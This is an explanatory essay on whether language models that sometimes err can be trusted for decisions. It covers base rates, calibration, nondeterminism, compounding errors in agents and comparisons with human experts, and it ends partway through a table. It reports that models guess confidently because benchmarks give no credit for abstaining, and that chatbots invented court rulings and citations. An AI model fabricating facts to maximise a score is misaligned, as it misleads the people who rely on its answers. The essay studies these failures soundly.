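# Whether Language Models That Sometimes Err Can Be Trusted for Decisions

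## Error rates, probabilities and repeatable tools

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a request. People use such models to summarise documents, answer factual questions, write software and estimate the chances of future events. Because the answers are sometimes wrong, some critics conclude that nobody should base a decision on these models. Others reply that people, formulas and weather models err too, so a language model should be compared with whatever would make the decision in its place. A third group holds that the tolerable amount of error differs from one decision to the next, and that someone has to work it out each time. Following the dispute requires a few ideas from statistics and a rough picture of how the models work.

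Suppose an analyst wants to know each morning whether yesterday's news reports contain signs of a particular kind of emerging crisis. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski works through a similar case in *Small hallucinations, big problems* (a "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model makes up). The crisis occurs a few times a decade, or on about one day in 1,000. Reading the reports takes a long time, so a language model reads them and flags the event if it detects it. Kucharski assumes that the model errs 1% of the time, whether by missing a real event or inventing one. One morning the model flags a crisis, and the analyst has to decide whether to alert anybody.

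If a crisis occurs on one morning in 1,000 and a model has a 1% error rate, the chance that a flagged crisis is real is about 9%, not 99%. Over 100,000 mornings, the crisis would occur on 100, and the model would flag 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900 mornings, so only 99 of its 1,098 flags would be genuine.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A system's error rate is the share of its outputs on a stated task that are wrong by a stated test. In the analyst's case, it counts both false alarms, where the model flags an event that is not there, and misses, where it fails to flag a real one. A program that printed "no event" every morning would miss every crisis, but its error rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the model's.

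Medical testing uses two separate measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A claim that a test is "95% accurate" doesn't specify which of these is 95%. Even if both are, a patient who tests positive needs to know the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the relevant population, to work out the chance of having it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have a disease. The test flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and 5% of the 9,900 who are well, which is 495 people. Of the 590 people flagged, 95 are ill, or about 16%.

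In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are true is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). This is a form of Bayes' theorem. The same test gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Alarms that are true | All-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |

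A test can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. The analyst's model raises about four flags a year, and checking four mornings' reports is far less work than reading all 365. When it raises a flag, the chance of a real event is 9%, up from 0.1%. Kucharski is more worried about people who track very many rare events at once. With 1,000 kinds of event, the same error rate would produce about eleven flags a day, ten of them false, and somebody would have to check them all. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed event does, which decision theorists combine into an expected loss.

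### Forecasts that do not come off

A statement such as "the crisis began yesterday" is already true or false when the model produces it, but a single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, because that forecast allowed a 30% chance of no rain. Still, a miss at 99% is much stronger evidence against a forecaster than a miss at 70%.

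Before an El Niño summer that many people expected to be hot and dry, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology gave a 60 to 80% chance of below-median rain across much of the country. Parts of the country then had a wet season, and the public complained. As The Conversation pointed out, the outlook had left a 20 to 40% chance of wetter conditions, and nobody could judge it from a single season. Checking a 60% forecast requires collecting many such forecasts and seeing whether the predicted outcome occurred about 60% of the time.

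Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the strict version of this definition, which the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1982. For every probability *t*, it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days with a forecast of *t*. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time by luck alone.

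Calibration alone is also not enough. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every day is calibrated but tells residents nothing about which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives a better score to calibrated forecasts that help tell rainy days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

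The forecaster who always says 30% would average 0.21. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, would average 0.09. Overstating confidence also worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 80%, and 0.20 by saying 100%.

### Repeatable, probabilistic and correct

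A deterministic tool gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. This is reliability in one sense, but the output can still be wrong. If a spreadsheet formula adds up rows 2 to 40 when the data run to row 41, it will return the same wrong total every time, and recalculating will not expose the mistake. Repeatability does let an auditor reproduce the fault, trace it to the formula and correct it once.

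The word "probabilistic" causes confusion because it can describe either an output that is a probability or a procedure that involves chance. A fixed formula for heart-attack risk may return 12% for a given patient every time, so it is deterministic even though its output is a probability. A language model, as companies usually run it, does involve chance in how it produces text.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request should produce the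 same text.

In practice, a language model at temperature zero often gives different responses to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

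The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the sum. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts then matched. Variation between runs at temperature zero is therefore more an engineering choice than a fixed property of language models. The repeatable calculations were slower, however. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two repeatable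 versions.

Variation between runs is also a poor guide to error. The Feynman test produced two different birthplaces, but both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A model can also be wrong on every run. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time, though the correct answer is one.

### Why models state falsehoods

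The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers trace such answers to the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text so that it learns which strings of words are likely. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has seen too little about a person can only spread its probability over many plausible dates, nearly all of them wrong. The researchers prove a lower bound on the rate at which the model generates errors. It is roughly twice the rate at which the model's own probabilities missort statements in a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. For facts without a pattern,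 this implies a simpler bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second stage tunes the model to give useful answers, and could in principle teach it to say "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so admitting ignorance earns the same score as a mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the birthday example again. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

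"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering and would do better to abstain. The scheme works only if the model has some usable signal of its own confidence.

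Researchers disagree about whether falsehoods are inevitable. In 2024 Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* reported a proof by three researchers in Singapore that for any language model there are solvable problems it cannot learn, on which it will hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for models that have completed just the first stage of training. They correctly note that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know", but such a system would leave most questions unanswered. The proof implies limits on what a model can know, but a model can avoid some of the resulting errors by declining to answer.

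### Measured error rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so the results measure performance on hard questions and are little guide to performance on everyday ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and had a "hallucination rate" of 11%. The company calculates that rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. The model therefore answered about 5% of all questions wrongly (11% of the remaining 42%), not 11%.

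Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon and made more than four times as many errors, because it left far fewer questions without a full answer. Someone who cannot check the answers has good reason to prefer Gemini, though Claude might well suit someone who can check each one easily.

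Error rates change even more when the task changes. The benchmark *HalluHard* (2026) has 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, each with follow-up questions. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time that Anthropic has since replaced, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Search helped proportionally more with invented sources than with unsupported claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that, on the research questions, search reduced the rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7% and the rate of claims not supported by their source from 83.9% to 29.5%.

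In the 2024 blog post *LLM error rates*, a former language-model developer objected to quoting a single error rate, asking what it would mean to say that "the human error rate is 5%" without naming a context. The objection also applies to the analyst's 1%. Kucharski took that figure from a leaderboard on which models summarise short documents, and called it optimistic. Spotting a rare crisis in a day's news is a different task, so the analyst would have to measure false alarms and misses on past reports before relying on any figure for it.

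## The case that error-prone output is unusable

Most people who reject language models for serious work accept that the models are usually right, but object that this isn't good enough. One version of this argument, from September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, compares a language model to a calculator. People use a calculator because they want the right answer every time, and they would throw out one that was sometimes wildly wrong without any sign of it. On this view, the fact that people also make mistakes doesn't excuse the model's errors, because people use calculators to be more accurate than they would be on their own.

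Critics also complain that nobody can predict where the models will fail. In April 2026 they said this of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then among the strongest public models, though they granted that such models sometimes solved difficult programming problems at the first attempt. A short conversation or a look at past work gives a fair idea of what a person can do, but the critics found no similar way to judge a model that could do multivariable calculus and still get a simple word problem wrong. In one of their examples, somebody asked Claude to explain a photograph of snow on a barn roof, and it replied with the differential equations for a sagging beam, although the roof was holding up all of the snow.

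The bluntest version is that 95% accuracy is useless for anything important. It seldom comes with a particular model or task attached, so there is little to check the figure against. Taken together, the complaints amount to an argument with three premises:

1. The model's error rate on the task is substantial.
2. The user cannot tell which outputs are wrong without doing the work again.
3. The decision cannot bear an undetected error.

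If all three conditions hold, a user who redoes the work every time saves nothing, and a user who acts on unchecked output will sooner or later act on an unacceptable error. Checking only some of the outputs doesn't help, because the user can't tell which ones need it. The model might still be useful for a second opinion, since the user can look again when its answer differs from their own, but it cannot take over any of the work. The argument is therefore valid, but we still need to find out how many real decisions meet all three conditions.

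### Invented rulings and an invented book

The best-documented failures are in court filings. Lawyers and people representing themselves have used chatbots to write legal briefs, and the chatbots have cited rulings that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By early May 2026 the total was 1,398.

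The penalties can be severe. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that a federal court had ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Judges and arbitrators have relied on invented rulings too. Charlotin lists cases in which a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award for this reason and Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order.

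In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the department's computer system for automating welfare penalties. According to Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book that did not exist. The report also cited non-existent academic papers and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a language-model service. CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded more than A$97,000 of its contract of about A$440,000. In November Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada.

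In all of these cases, someone treated unchecked output as finished work. Whether the output was unusable depends on how often such errors occur and whether anyone could have found them easily.

### How often the output is wrong

Charlotin's totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no invented material or how many invented rulings went unnoticed. A test of the tools themselves is more informative. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that look up documents before they answer still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Current tools may do better, but rates like these are substantial for anyone who plans to file the result unread.

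The same model's error rate is far lower on other tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on 52 kinds of document. They used pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference counts as damage. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had damaged about 25% of the content on average. These are the same models that the critics of April 2026 had in mind. But on Python code, 17 of the 19 models did almost no damage.

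These results support the complaint about unpredictability, because a user who had seen only the Python results would have badly misjudged the models' work on other documents. They are also evidence against any claim that the error rate is substantial everywhere. Unpredictability is a bigger problem for somebody who brings a new kind of question every day than for an organisation that gives a model the same task thousands of times, because the organisation can measure the error rate on past cases.

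The calculator comparison is sound for tasks a calculator can do. A language model that got one sum in ten wrong would be a poor substitute, and it is better to use a calculator or have the model use one. But no calculator can summarise a day's news or draft a legal motion, so for those tasks the comparison only sets a standard that no available tool meets.

### What it takes to find the errors

Users can often find errors without redoing the work, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives the results of the company LawDistrict's sorting of 3,609 errors in court filings by type. Invented cases made up 53%, and a lawyer can expose one by searching for its name in a legal database. Another 20% were false quotations, which take slightly longer to check because the lawyer has to open the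 real ruling and search the text. Most of the rest (26% of the total) misdescribed real cases. To catch those, the lawyer must read and understand the ruling, but that is still less work than researching the whole question. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, pointed out in KIOS's article that lawyers have to do this reading anyway. Professional rules make them responsible for the accuracy of whatever they cite.

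A reader cannot spot an invented citation by looking at it, because real citations follow a standard format that a model can easily imitate, and no lawyer knows every past case. Charlotin made this point in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and concluded that the only way to know whether a case exists is to check. The article also describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk checked a first draft that Claude had written and found made-up quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

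The Deloitte report was just as easy to check. Rudge knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of the book and its title was outside the professor's field. Someone without his knowledge could have searched a library catalogue. But the department had paid for an independent review, and people commission those partly to avoid doing the checking themselves.

Checking some claims requires the user to repeat the model's work. Suppose a model writes in a brief that no court has ever ruled the other way. A single contrary ruling would refute this, so to confirm it the lawyer has to search all the rulings that might be relevant, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Similarly, to find out what a model left out of a summary, the user has to read the original.

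Kucharski's crisis analyst faces both situations with one model. When the model flags a crisis, the analyst can read that day's reports and see whether the event is there. When the model flags nothing, the analyst would have to read all the reports to confirm that there was no crisis. At the rates Kucharski assumed, however, only about one in 100,000 of these all-clears would be wrong. The analyst may well accept that risk unless a missed crisis would be disastrous.

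### What an undetected error does

Some uses can tolerate many errors. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a black box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of its hypotheses are false and the other half are as important as relativity. Scientists would have to test about two hypotheses for each true one, and Alexander thought the box would still become the most valuable object in the world. He guessed the same would be true at a success rate of 10%, or even 1%, when each discovery would take about 100 tests. Nobody relies on a hypothesis until it has passed a test, so a false one wastes only the effort of testing it.

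Alexander was writing about eccentric thinkers such as Isaac Newton, who worked on Bible codes as well as gravity. He cautioned that if 99 of a person's ideas are bad, the hundredth is more likely to have a hidden flaw, even if it looks good. He also said that readers who cannot tell when a source is wrong should stick to sources with a reliable record. One commenter added that even people looking only for ideas can waste a lot of time on a persuasive and dishonest source, and Alexander replied that he wished he had included more warnings.

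These conditions matter for language models, whose false statements can be as fluent as their true ones. The box is valuable because experiments would expose its false hypotheses. The example shows that a source with a 50% error rate can still be valuable, but it doesn't justify relying on one without testing its claims. It also assumes that the true hypotheses are extraordinarily valuable, and correct answers to most requests to a language model are worth much less.

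Even errors that nobody catches in time don't always change the outcome. The judge in Louisiana granted part of the lawyer's motion despite the false quotations, and Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Deloitte said its corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department said it had kept the substance of the review. Both had an interest in saying so. If they are right, the findings never depended on the invented references, but readers of the original report couldn't have known that.

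By contrast, the award in Quebec was annulled and the order in Georgia was vacated because of errors. When an error can invalidate a decision, somebody has to check every citation before anyone signs, so a language model is useful only if it saves more time than the checking takes.

### Errors over many steps

A model that is accurate enough for a single answer may still be too unreliable for a long job. Companies increasingly run language models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching for files, editing them and running programs. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nothing repairs a failed step, the probability that all *t* steps succeed is *p*ᵗ. That probability is about 36% for 20 steps at 95% each, and about 37% for 100 steps at 99% each.

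| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used an argument of this kind in a 2023 debate, with a slide that called such models "doomed". But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula also implies that small improvements in accuracy have large effects. The number of steps that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single questions can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

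The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent and never corrected, and that a single error ruins the whole result. Research since 2025 has cast doubt on each assumption, though not always in the models' favour.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of having made a mistake. The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of previous answers, the less accurate the models were on the 100th turn.

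Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5, which also does this, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the simple formula, that accuracy would require an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

The evidence about the error rate on more realistic tasks has changed direction twice. The research organisation METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take to do the same tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's early results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. At a constant risk, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord thought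 the pattern suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The best agent in those results was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the idea that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded Ord that the risk falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-risk formula predicts, and worse on short ones. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. These data therefore don't show how much an agent could take on in work that needs such reliability.

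*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that results of this kind cannot reveal whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. It will succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would succeed on only 36% of two-hour tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

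If failures were mostly bad luck, an agent would often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next attempt at the same task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao's own estimates from repeated runs suggest that the risk of failure rises during a task for five leading models in one METR release. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. A rising risk is also only one possible explanation, because human working time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

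The agreement between runs means that an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A user who learns which ones can avoid them, but retrying a failed task will often produce another failure.

The assumption that nothing corrects an error is now the weakest of the four. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read transcripts of agents at work and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while an early GPT-4 model tended to repeat the action that had failed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built correction into every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. The system chose each move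 by a vote among several runs of a fairly small model, and it finished without an error.

A 1% error rate per step would normally end such an attempt after about 100 moves. The method requires steps small enough that the model's most likely answer is the right one, and the researchers divided the puzzle into those steps themselves. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that long chains of steps can succeed, but much office work can't be divided into steps like these.

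One error also doesn't usually ruin everything. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes this criticism of its own use of the formula, noting that one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't make the task fail. In the document-editing experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after two edits. If every later pair of edits had done proportionally the same damage, 56% would have remained after 20 edits, but 71.5% did.

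The damage was also very uneven. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of it came from a few edits that each caused a loss of at least ten percentage points, while other edits left the document almost intact. About 45% of GPT-5.4's runs and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's went through all 20 edits without a loss that large. Somebody who compared the document before and after each edit would have a good chance of noticing such a loss, but somebody who saw only the final version might not know that anything was missing. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, has the same worry about agents that offer to do a legal job from start to finish. He says in KIOS's article that mistakes happen once the middle steps are out of sight, and that even careful lawyers will miss things in work they took no part in.

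## The case that every way of deciding errs

If a language model isn't used to make a decision, a person or a formula will make it, or nobody will and things will stay as they are. Each of these alternatives also goes wrong some of the time. Defenders of the models conclude that an error rate means little until someone compares it with the alternative's, and that the choice should depend on which of the two errs less, or does less harm when it errs. Suppose clerks send 15 of every 100 complaints to the wrong department and a model would misdirect 10. An office that rejects the model because it makes mistakes will make five more mistakes per 100 complaints than if it had used the model.

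This reply is strongest against the premise that some decisions cannot tolerate an undetected error. People make undetected errors too, so anyone who took the premise literally would have to forbid surgeons to operate and judges to pass sentence. The reply also answers the calculator comparison, because people would use a slightly faulty calculator if it were still more accurate than mental arithmetic and they had nothing better. Kucharski's crisis analyst is in that position, since he or she has no time to read the day's reports and would miss every crisis without the model.

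### Experts against simple formulas

Psychologists have been making this kind of comparison since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information about a case in their head, while in statistical prediction the information goes into a formula derived from past cases. Meehl reviewed 20 studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the formulas did better overall. Eleven years later Meehl could find only one example of experts doing better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that example.

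In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that had predicted human health or behaviour both by formula and by expert judgement. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were roughly equal in accuracy, but applying a formula usually costs much less than paying an expert.

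The formulas don't even have to be good ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked at graduate students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee's ratings of the students correlated at 0.19 with their teachers' later ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When Dawes put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them up, the total correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But equally weighted sums also predicted better than the average judge in all four other data sets Dawes tabulated.

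A dean objected that the formula's correlation with students' later success was only about 0.4 and the committee's was 0.2. "Twice nothing is nothing," the dean said. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming some other method could predict the rest. Much of a student's later success depends on luck and events nobody can foresee at admission. Similarly, a tool that often errs may still be the most accurate one available.

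Dawes explains these results by arguing that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

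Experts are also inconsistent. Researchers can estimate how much weight an expert gives each piece of information and build a formula that uses the same weights. The formula often predicts better than the expert, as it did for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the expert's policy consistently, whereas the expert's judgment varies with mood, context and the previous case. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) reports that experienced radiologists who see the same chest X-ray on two occasions contradict themselves about 20% of the time on whether it is normal.

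Experts disagree with one another too. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the chance of a disease in five cases, before and after a test result. Their estimates varied much more than those of two language models on the same cases.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes decisions should sometimes defer to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old. But this research supports comparing ways of deciding more than it supports using language models. The formulas that outperformed experts were fixed, and researchers had tested them against known outcomes. Dawes's claim also covers only cases in which the expert and the formula have the same information and can express it in numbers or categories.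 In some ways a language model is more like the expert. It reads loosely organised text, combines the information in a way that nobody has written down, and may give a different answer if asked again.

### Giving up on a tool after seeing it err

Goldberg also devised a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis, and Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever beaten it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and then dropped it because it made obvious errors.

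Dietvorst and his co-workers showed that this reaction is common. In their first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted, from application data, where past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw how the model had done on 15 students, some saw how they had done themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own next ten predictions or on the model's.

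The people who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, this was clearly true even of those who had watched the model beat the human forecaster. Two of the experiments used a different task, on airline passenger numbers, in which people's errors were on average nearly twice as large as the model's. In all four experiments, seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it, but seeing the human forecaster's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

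The model was not very accurate either. The first experiment paid a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth, up to $10. The model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants. By that standard, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time, but it was still the better choice.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, though they acknowledge earlier evidence that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. According to Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

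Someone who abandons a language model after one absurd answer may be making the same mistake as the hospital. But the people in these experiments rejected a model that was more accurate than they were, and most of those who saw both sets of predictions recognized this. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to lose confidence in a tool after seeing it fail. Algorithm aversion can explain why people don't use a good tool, but it isn't evidence that any particular tool is good.

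### How often experts are wrong

Skilled people's error rates can be high. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at financial ratios for 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They misclassified 26% of the firms on average, where guessing would have misclassified half. Using a single ratio, assets to liabilities, misclassified 20%, and only nine of the officers did better. The best of several ratios tested on only 60 firms would look good partly by luck, but that doesn't affect the officers' own error rate.

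Medicine provides the most direct comparisons between experts and language models. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models reached the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time. In the 17 studies that also tested doctors, expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points worse than the models to 15.7 points better. That interval is wide enough to include a large advantage for either side, so the result does not establish that the models equal junior doctors, though people often read it that way.

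Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the studies used few test cases or because nobody knew whether the models had seen the cases in training. Grawitch adds in *AI Performs Good Enough* (2026) that average performance is a poor guide to complicated cases in which one missed detail has serious consequences. Whether junior-level accuracy is good enough also depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. It would be a step down for a patient who would otherwise see a specialist, but it could be a great improvement for one who would see nobody.

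The pooled results are weak evidence about current models because most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, on the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors worked from the same records. Two other doctors graded all the diagnoses without knowing which came from a machine, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom each diagnostician named the right condition or one very close to it.

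| Stage of care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Examination by emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

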